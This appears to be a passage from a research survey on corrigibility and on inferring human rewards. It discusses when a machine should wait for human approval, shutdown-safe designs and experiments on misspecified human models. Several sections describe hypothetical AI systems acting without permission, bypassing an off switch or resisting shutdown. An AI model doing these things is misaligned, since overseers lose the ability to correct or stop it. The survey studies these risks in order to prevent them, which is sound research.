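In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she can observe whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI can observe whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

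| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for approval, the person doesn't know whether she is approving legacy or modern code. Her best policy is then to let the code run only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The machine does better by running legacy code at once and waiting only with modern code. She can then infer that any request concerns modern code, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

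Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the machine's observations add nothing to the person's, and that never waiting is optimal if the person's observations add nothing to the machine's. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine always waits if the person sees only the first digit. If she sees the full number, the best joint plan is for the machine to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. A limited message channel can also reduce deference, and in some games a single extra message takes the machine from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the machine can report everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again.

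The average reward goes up in each of these games, so they don't show that the machine harms the person. But they make a failure to wait harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the machine's prior is wrong or that the machine is correctly using information the person lacks.

### Corrigibility without uncertainty about reward

Other researchers try to build corrigible machines, which accept correction and shutdown, without relying on the machine's uncertainty about its reward. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single reward with five, ranked by priority: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The deference reward is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or shutting down unasked. The weights are far enough apart that a lower-ranked reward can't outweigh a higher one.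 For example, if task rewards lie between −20 and 20, bypassing the switch can gain at most 40 on the task, and the penalty is larger than 40.

Such a machine waits even if it is certain the action is worth +10. A sign error in the task reward wouldn't change this, as long as the rewards stay within the assumed limits. The drawback is that it also waits for people who often err, including the toddler in the car.

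Nayebi also allows for errors in the learned rewards and in planning. In the single-decision case, the probability of a safety failure is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the loss from imperfect planning, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned overall utility for any possible history, and $C$ is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. This bound is useful only if the learned utility is accurate everywhere, including in situations that the training data didn't cover. Nor would the ranking help Carey's machine that confuses two actions, if one of them is waiting. Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that a machine can meet the criteria and still do harm on average, and his guarantee of net benefit needs a person who presses the switch whenever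 she has reason to.

Elliott Thornley proposes a machine with incomplete preferences, which compares only histories of the same length. It has no preference between running for a longer or shorter time, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown and run longer. *The Veto Variable* points out that this doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about the objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the approach can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because a machine with a very small chance of continuing through a shutdown command acts as if continuing were guaranteed.

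*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the goal. The new goal requires only that machines not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, and it allows them to encourage a request when their own actions would lead to catastrophe. The car could then ignore the toddler, but the designer has to specify the circumstances correctly.

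## Experiments with simulated people

Worst-case theorems don't show how much error a wrong prior or human model usually causes. A simulation can measure this, because the experimenter writes the simulated person's reward function and can compare it with the one the learner infers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that this is hard to measure with real people. Experimenters can't choose a volunteer's biases, and they would need a human model of their own to check the learner's answer. But a simulated person has only the biases somebody thought to program.

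### How fast the reward error grows

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a better human model reliably leads to a better reward function. Their learner picks the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the observed behaviour most probable under its human model. They measure the reward error as the squared Euclidean distance between $\tilde\theta$ and the true parameters $\theta^*$, and the human-model error as the KL divergence from the person's real policy $\pi^*$ to the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$.

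The first theorem is pessimistic. It says that for any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who stays arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward function, but whose recorded actions lead the learner to more than half the maximum possible squared error. Each recorded action is also the one with the highest probability density for that person.

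An example from their appendix shows how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. She behaves as the model predicts, except that if she prefers low numbers, she also greatly overrates a tiny interval near the top. The learner sees one number from that interval and concludes that she prefers high numbers. Suppose the interval is a trillionth of the range wide and the overrating makes it a billion times more attractive. The KL divergence is then only about 0.01 nats, but she picks a number in the interval only about once in 1,700 choices, so a record like this would be rare. Hong and colleagues note more generally that the construction places the bias at exactly the recorded actions, and that the person would rarely take actions similar to them.

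Their second theorem is the optimistic one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The left side averages over the records the person might produce. The right side averages over the states she actually visits and involves only her true parameters. The constant $c$ comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least $c$ everywhere under both the real and the assumed policy.

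With unlimited data, the bound follows from how well the true parameters fit the person's behaviour. Under the assumed model, they fit worse than a perfect fit by exactly the KL divergence, so they fit worse than the best-fitting parameters by at most that much. The fit worsens at least quadratically with distance from the best-fitting parameters, so a small divergence means the true parameters must be close to them. The bound on the squared distance is proportional to the divergence, so a designer has to make the divergence four times smaller to halve the bound on the distance.

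Hong and colleagues think log-concavity is natural for many policies. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. But they found a counterexample in a grid of nine squares, where going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee can be too weak to use. Suppose the doughnut learner considers net values between −3 and 3. With the later cost fixed at 2, the person acts as if every doughnut were worth 1.4 more than it is. The KL divergence is 0.24 nats and $c$ is 0.012, so the bound allows an error of 6.3, which is larger than the whole 6-unit range. The actual error is 1.4, which is enough to reverse the sign of the inferred value.

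The paper also bounds the divergence itself for particular biases. If the person discounts at $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500 nats. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would never be off by more than 1.6. The formula proves that the error vanishes as the bias does, but gives little idea of its size.

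### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

In Hong and colleagues' first set of simulations, a person crosses an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava worth nothing, and can settle for a waypoint worth 1. Her moves go astray 30 per cent of the time. The learner has to infer only the goal's value, searching between 1 and 4. One person underestimates how often her moves go astray, so she heads for the goal even when the waypoint is closer and safer. Another discounts the future too steeply and stops at the waypoint.

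In three versions of the grid, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors. The same misjudgement of the risk of slipping caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the simulated person's behaviour more there. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the misjudgement did.

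The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push, and others were still learning to play, which the researchers simulated by stopping a training algorithm early. The results followed the same pattern as in the first set.

For the last test, the researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled attempts of ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's human model began as a near-optimal player, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. The reward error shrank as the model came closer to the human policy, and there was no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

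These tests were easy. The learner had to find one number between 1 and 4, so it could not conclude that the person likes lava. In the last test, each improvement also moved the model directly towards the right answer, which a designer can't arrange without knowing how people really behave.

### Why the optimistic and pessimistic theorems can both hold

Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a good guarantee when the discount rate is even slightly wrong, while the bound above shrinks smoothly to zero. The results differ mainly because strong log-concavity excludes the cases their theorems rely on. A function that curves downwards everywhere has only one peak, so only one reward function can fit the behaviour best. In the bakery example, infinitely many reward functions led to the same walks, so no positive $c$ exists. Hong and colleagues also assume that the best-fitting parameters are unique,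 because they regard identifiability as a separate question. They limit the size of rewards too, which was enough to keep the error small in the bakery example.

The two sets of theorems also use different measures of reward error, Euclidean distance for Hong and colleagues and STARC for Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues give a bound that is an average over records for one true reward function, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function the person might have.

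Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward function. They also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and note that the paper doesn't establish whether to expect it in typical cases. The objection about uniqueness seems decisive for a learner with a flexible reward function, such as a neural network. The optimistic result is more useful to a designer who already knows the form of the reward and needs to estimate only a few parameters. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it. The bound also doesn't limit the harm in a new environment, where a small error in the inferred reward could do more harm.

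### Options the person never considered

All of these simulated people choose from the same actions that the learner assumes are available to them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the two sets of actions differ. In its example, a shop sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy pack and in a cheap, dull one with extra peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

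Suppose the cheap pack is worth 2 more to her, and the robot starts with even odds between this and the opposite preference. With $\beta = 1$, one purchase raises the probability of the wrong preference to 88 per cent, and three purchases raise the odds in its favour to 400 to one. If the robot's model had accounted for her seeing only one pack, her purchases would have left the odds even.

Freedman and colleagues classified such errors by comparing the person's list of options with the list the robot assumes she has. They simulated demonstrations in four grids with lava and drew 24 random pairs of lists for each class. In the table, regret is how much less reward the robot gets than a robot with the right list, so a negative number means the wrong list helped.

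| Class | Best option is on | Robot's list | Average regret | Robot tends to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | both lists | leaves out some of her options | 0.04 | overconfident |
| A2 | both lists | has all her options and more | −0.04 | underconfident |
| A3 | both lists | overlaps with hers | −0.001 | overconfident |
| B2 | the robot's list only | has all her options and more | 0.23 | underconfident |
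| B3 | the robot's list only | overlaps with hers | 2.06 | neither, consistently |

Most errors did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every class. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, one of which accounts for about half of it. In these cases, the person chose the best of several bad options, but her choice was the worst one on the robot's list. The robot therefore concluded that she wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of what she wanted. This kind of error also happens to the peanut shopper, who belongs to B2, because she had only one option. It normally can't happen in B2, because the robot's list usually includes something worse that the person turned down.

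A theorem explains why the averages for A1 and A2 are near zero. If the person would choose the same thing from either list, and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped, the expected regret is exactly zero, because swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain. Real mistakes are probably less balanced, since a robot that knows everything in the shop will usually have a longer list than the shopper.

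Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end. She therefore overlooked a route that avoided the lava altogether and demonstrated a long route through the lava instead. The resulting regret was 0.67.

The experiments suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This has a drawback that the experiments left out. When someone does something that isn't on the list, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and switch to a safe policy. A longer list gives it fewer such warnings, and may add options, like the cheap peanuts, that she never noticed.

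### When biased people reveal more

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of imperfect planner, each made by changing one part of the equation an optimal planner solves. The changes included noise, optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. They then gave a Bayesian learner the correct model of each planner and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward function, out of 64 candidates, in small random decision problems. For every kind except loss aversion, some degree of bias led to better inference than full rationality, although they had expected a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

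In a simulation of a driver merging into traffic, the learner can infer more about the driver's preferences when she is short-sighted. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares about speed, so this behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed overtakes by going off the road. With four candidate reward functions, the learner starts with $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats of uncertainty. Watching a driver who plans seven steps ahead removed 0.004 nats, and watching one who plans three steps ahead removed 0.70 nats.

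The benefit depends on the learner having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had it assume Boltzmann rationality for everyone, its inferences were often far worse, and sometimes worse than the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes she considered both infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

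This result seems to conflict with the mild errors in the lander and grid experiments because the two papers score the learner differently. Chan and colleagues use the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, even when the estimate is close to the truth. A learner that is certain the goal is worth 2.9 when it is worth 3 has a small error by distance but a very large log loss. The doughnut learner with two hypotheses had an expected log loss of about 20 nats after 100 observations, compared with 0.69 for a learner with no observations. The log loss is arguably the more relevant measure for a machine that decides whether to defer to people, because overconfidence makes it stop deferring.

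The learner often needed only a rough model of the bias. When it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it usually did much better than with the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, though they acknowledge that this would need testing with real people and that fully exploiting a bias requires a precise model of it.

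### Learning the bias from data

A designer may not know which bias to assume. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

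They tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their learner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The learner can adjust the network to match what a person does, or keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function. Since any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions:

- The person plans in the same way in similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. It also isn't enough, since someone who pursues a goal perfectly is still indistinguishable from someone who perfectly avoids the opposite goal.
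- In addition, either the person is close to optimal, or the designer knows her reward function for some of the tasks.

The experiments tested the method on simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids. There were six types (optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter), each with and without random noise. A learner given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations inferred reward functions that led to 90 per cent of the maximum reward, on average. One that started from a near-optimal planner reached 86 per cent. The same network reached 80 per cent when it had to assume Boltzmann rationality and 67 per cent when it had to assume optimality.

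But the network was only an approximate planner, and in some cases this lost more reward than the flexibility gained. With an optimal person, an exact planner got 98 per cent of the reward and the learned planners about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, but their full results are more mixed. Without noise, the exact planner did better for all six types, even though it had the wrong model for five of them. With noise, it did much worse for most types, and for two of them it got only 9 per cent of the reward. The task also made some biases harmless, because a robot that knows which square is best can go there and stay.

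The table shows a comparison from the appendix of how three learners performed with an optimal person, which is relevant to the earlier argument that accurate prediction does not guarantee the right reward function. The last column gives the share of her actions that each learner predicted correctly when the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same.

| Learner | Reward obtained | Actions predicted |
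|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98% | 26% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 89% | 64% |
| Learned planner, with no such start | 3% | 72% |

The learner that predicted best had inferred an almost worthless reward function. The prediction scores are hard to interpret because many squares have several equally good moves, but a designer who used them to choose among these learners would have picked the worst one.

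### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer can also write a reward function and have the machine treat it as evidence of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the feature weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\phi(\xi)$ the features of a path $\xi$. The human model is then Boltzmann-rational:

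$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi \text{ from a robot trained on } \tilde w\big]\Big)$$

The expectation covers only the training environment. If that environment contains no lava, every weight on lava explains her choice equally well, so the posterior on that weight is the same as the prior, whatever number she wrote.

Computing this likelihood exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward function she might have written. In a simpler approximation, the robot computes how it would behave in training under the written reward, treats that behavior as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and runs ordinary IRL.

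A robot that is uncertain about rewards won't necessarily act cautiously. Suppose a short cut crosses an unfamiliar surface, and the robot's estimates of the surface's reward are spread evenly from −10 to 10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample reward weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them, which made it go around the surface. The same method would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are highly rewarding.

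*Inverse Reward Design* tested robots in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The designer wrote a reward with only dirt, grass and a target in mind, but 5 per cent of the squares in the new environment were lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that treated it as evidence of what the designer wanted mostly avoided it. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but lava later looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot that treated the reward as evidence went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

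In those tests the robot had either a ready-made feature for lava or sensor readings that distinguished lava from other terrain. The researchers then removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square. The robot could still avoid lava because lava produced unusual measurements. It did much less well when the designer had written her reward in terms of a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that sum. A robot that took the written reward literally also did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

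The method therefore doesn't require anyone to foresee the hazard, but the hazard has to affect the features. A robot whose sensors don't register the sleeping baby has no unusual reading to make it cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the prior must include a reasonable approximation to the true reward function. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would approximate that function well.

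Another weakness of worst-case planning is that it depends on what counts as zero. An option whose features are all zero has a reward of zero under every hypothesis, so it looks safe even if the designer's encoding made those features zero by accident. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best reference point was the average of the features in training, which made the robot fall back on familiar behaviour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related cautious method that favours plans whose reward varies little across sampled weights.

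In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer gives the robot more evidence by writing a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot combines them into one posterior over the true reward function. The calculation treats the written rewards as independent given the true one. But a designer who forgets to account for lava once will probably forget every time, so ten written rewards may contain no more information about lava than one.

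## Experiments with real people

Researchers who work with real people don't know the true reward function, so most of them assign the goal. They show a volunteer a path for a robot arm, a list of rewards or a blueprint, and ask her to act as if it were her own goal. They can then measure the machine's error, provided that people pursue an assigned goal much as they pursue their own.

### Corrections that no feature explains

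In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm carries a cup while a person stands next to it. She can push the arm as it moves, and the robot treats each push as evidence about its feature weights. Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for distance from people. If she pushes the arm away from her body and this also brings the cup closer to the table, an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup low and keeps it low from then on.

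The remedy relies on people not wasting effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down. Pushing mostly sideways is a poor way to lower a cup, so a person who does that probably wanted something else. For each push, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push. It then works out how the features of the new path, $\Phi(\xi_H)$, differ from those of the old one, $\Phi(\xi_R)$.
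2. It searches for the smallest push $u^*$ that would have produced the same features.
3. It compares the effort in the actual push $u$ with the effort in $u^*$, and so estimates how reliably the person seems to be acting:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

4. It turns $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that the push was about a feature it knows. The researchers had calibrated this step on recorded pushes whose purpose they knew.
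5. It changes its weights in proportion to $p$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and $\alpha$ is a step size. The weights are penalties, so the minus sign reduces the penalty on whatever the push increased. In made-up units, a push of squared size 10 gives a $\hat\beta$ of 3.5 if a squared size of 9 would have been enough, and 0.44 if 2 would have been. The ordinary method always sets $p$ to 1. When $p$ is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

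These steps approximate a Bayesian calculation over every combination of weights and $\beta$, which is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) used a discretised version of that calculation for whole demonstrations, where speed matters less. The length of the weight vector was fixed, since larger weights could otherwise cancel a lower $\beta$. If no weights explain a demonstration, the posterior moves to the lowest values of $\beta$. A low $\beta$ keeps the robot's beliefs about the weights close to the prior, as a small exponent does in a tempered likelihood, but here the robot infers $\beta$ from the person's behaviour.

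For the 2018 method, Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to push the robot to correct the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. They then computed what $\hat\beta$ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. $\hat\beta$ was higher for pushes about an included feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for the others. But it varied widely among pushes about included features. By the standard conversion from the reported statistic, whether the feature was included explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in $\hat\beta$, so a single push will often not be enough to tell whether the model includes the feature being corrected.

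A user study, also with 12 people, compared the method with ordinary learning on four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for, which let them measure regret as the gap between the features of that path and those of the path the robot took. When the feature was missing, the method led to lower regret (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). Across all four tasks, the choice of method explains about 4 per cent of the variation in regret, by the same conversion.

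Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one. It also doesn't identify the missing feature.

The robot can learn too little from someone who wants the cup lower but pushes at a clumsy angle, because she looks like someone with an unknown motive. It can also learn the wrong thing, which is harder to fix. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may explain a push fairly well with the features it has and treat the rest as slight noise. If a person wants the arm away from her body, and the easiest way to move it there is also the easiest way to lower it, $\hat\beta$ is high and the robot learns about the table. A richer set of features makes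 this error more likely, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single push. Only more, and more varied, input would expose it. The test by Milli and colleagues failed in a similar way when the owner always ordered the slowest route.

The 2020 paper suggests that when a robot's confidence is low, it could stop and ask, or discard the correction and carry on. Discarding the correction seems risky in the example above, where the push that the robot can't explain comes from someone trying to keep the arm away from her.

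Both papers treat each push as separate evidence, but people often need several pushes to express one wish. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) has the robot interpret the pushes together. Its human model includes a trade-off between improving the robot's motion immediately and improving it over the whole task. In remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their goals better when the robot considered the sequence than when it learned from each push separately or waited for the final path.

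### People who teach and people who just act

People may also act differently because they know a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who simply does the task well, from a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that inform the robot. The robot has to assume one or the other, and Milli and Dragan examine which assumption is safer.

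Suppose the owner shows the robot one route for carrying the cup. She cares either about the rug alone or about the rug and noise, and the robot considers these equally likely. Two routes avoid the rug, one through the kitchen and one past the nursery. If she cares about noise, she takes the kitchen route. If she cares only about the rug, a literal owner picks either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic owner goes past the nursery to show that noise doesn't matter to her.

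Suppose the robot sees her take the kitchen route. It is certain that she cares about noise if it assumes she is teaching, but gives this a probability of two thirds if it assumes she is just acting. The robot gets a payoff of 1 for adopting the right goal, 0 for adopting the wrong one and 0.9 for asking her first, so it asks only if it assumes she is just acting. The table gives the average payoffs.

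| | Owner just acts | Owner teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she just acts | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| Robot assumes she teaches | 0.75 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four payoffs come in this order in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Write $U(\text{person}, \text{robot's assumption})$ for the payoff. Then

$$U(\text{teach}, \text{teach}) \ge U(\text{teach}, \text{act}) \ge U(\text{act}, \text{act}) \ge U(\text{act}, \text{teach})$$

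The first and last steps hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person responds optimally to a literal robot. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is just acting still benefits from her teaching, while a robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching does worst.

The theorem ranks payoffs, but it doesn't rank the losses from the two errors. In the table, wrongly assuming that people teach lowers the payoff by 0.175 compared with the right assumption, and wrongly assuming that they don't teach lowers it by 0.05. But if asking is worth only 0.7, the losses become 0.025 and 0.15. So a designer who has good reason to think that people teach may still want to assume it.

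Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported the theorem and showed how sensitive the pedagogic assumption is. The example suggests that this is partly because a robot that assumes the person is teaching draws conclusions from what she didn't do, such as going past the nursery. Those conclusions are wrong if her idea of a helpful demonstration differs from the robot's.

### What people compare when they compare clips

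When people choose between two clips, the standard human model in RLHF assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and propose regret as an alternative. Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula but give a clip $\sigma$ different scores:

$$g_{\text{return}}(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad g_{\text{regret}}(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

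The advantage $A^*(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ minus the value of the best action in the same state. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so the second score measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) adapts an example from Knox and colleagues that shows how much the partial-return and regret models can differ. An agent can take a safe exit worth 0 or walk to a fork, where one branch wins 10 and the other loses 10. One clip shows the agent taking the exit, and another shows it walking to the fork. Both stop after the first step, so neither contains any reward. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that nearly everyone will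 prefer the walk to the fork, because a competent agent would go on to win.

Knox and colleagues tested the models with people they had taught the rewards of a delivery-driving game, so they had a true reward function for comparison. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that fitted the true rewards better.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, it treats advantages as rewards. In the example, it assigns reaching the fork itself a reward 10 higher than taking the safe exit. This is harmless while the winning branch exists, but if the fork later becomes a dead end worth 0, a machine using the learned rewards will still give up almost 10 in reward to get there. The system that inferred that Miriam enjoyed vaccinations made the same kind of mistake.

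The usual response to a mismatch like this is to change the human model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead, without changing what they want. They ran three human studies, one for each of these interventions:

- They showed people the quantities in the assumed model, such as the regret of each clip.
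- They trained people to judge clips by a particular model.
- They changed the wording of the question.

All three types had significant effects. The first needs the true reward function to compute those quantities, so it can't be used directly when the designer is trying to learn that function. Training people on a game with known rewards and then asking them about something else avoids this problem, but it assumes the habit carries over.

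### What labellers believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that people imagine an agent that acts perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people instead imagine the agent they think they are training. Their model therefore replaces $A^*$ with the advantage under the policy a labeller expects. If a labeller expects the agent to take the losing branch 60 per cent of the time, walking to the fork is worth −2 to her. Their model predicts that she will prefer the walk only 12 per cent of the time, although her reward function has not changed.

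To test whether such beliefs matter, they recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time in a way that would be dangerous if done badly, and the other drove more cautiously.

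After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, this would mean a random person from the first group gave more cautious answers than a random person from the second about 65 per cent of the time. The control group didn't differ significantly from either.

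The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, and more than 40 per cent of the recruits failed the quality checks. The result therefore applies to attentive people who feel sure of their answers. It also does not show how differently a car trained on those answers would drive.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated that kind of effect. Their agent crossed a grid with two cliffs and moved at random with a fixed probability, while simulated labellers assumed their own value for that probability. The table shows some of the average returns after training.

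| Agent's random moves | Labeller assumes 0% | Labeller assumes 30% | Labeller assumes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 1.71 | 3.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 | −4.14 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −8.18 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in each of these rows, but not when the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time. In that case, labellers who assumed a perfect agent did better (3.11) than those with the correct belief (1.47). In this grid, underrating a perfect agent worsened results much more than overrating a clumsy one.

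The paper also proves a bound for a simple case, in which people give error-free answers about one-step clips and the trained policy respects all of them. If a labeller's estimate of an action's value is off by at most $\delta$ from the ideal belief, the expected return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is $100\,\delta$. The ideal belief is the one that leads to the best policy training can produce, so to hold it, a labeller would need to know how training will turn out. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about the agent's limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of questions.

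### An assistant that helps people build houses

The human models so far are formulas with at most a few adjustable numbers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with models learned from recordings of people. The task is an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person can see a blueprint of a house, and an assistant that can't see it has to help her build it. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

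The assistant learns by playing with a simulated person. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search through possible moves uses these predictions to choose an action. The prior comes from the houses in the training set, and the human model is the simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight of these:

- Two models learned to build houses by reinforcement learning alone. One used an algorithm called PPO with an entropy bonus, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational, and the other used AlphaZero, an algorithm known for playing chess and Go.
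- Three models imitated recordings of real people, a method called behaviour cloning. They differed in whether the people in the recordings built alone, with a human helper, or both.
- Three models used a method called piKL, which starts from a cloned model and searches for moves that are both human-like and good for the task.

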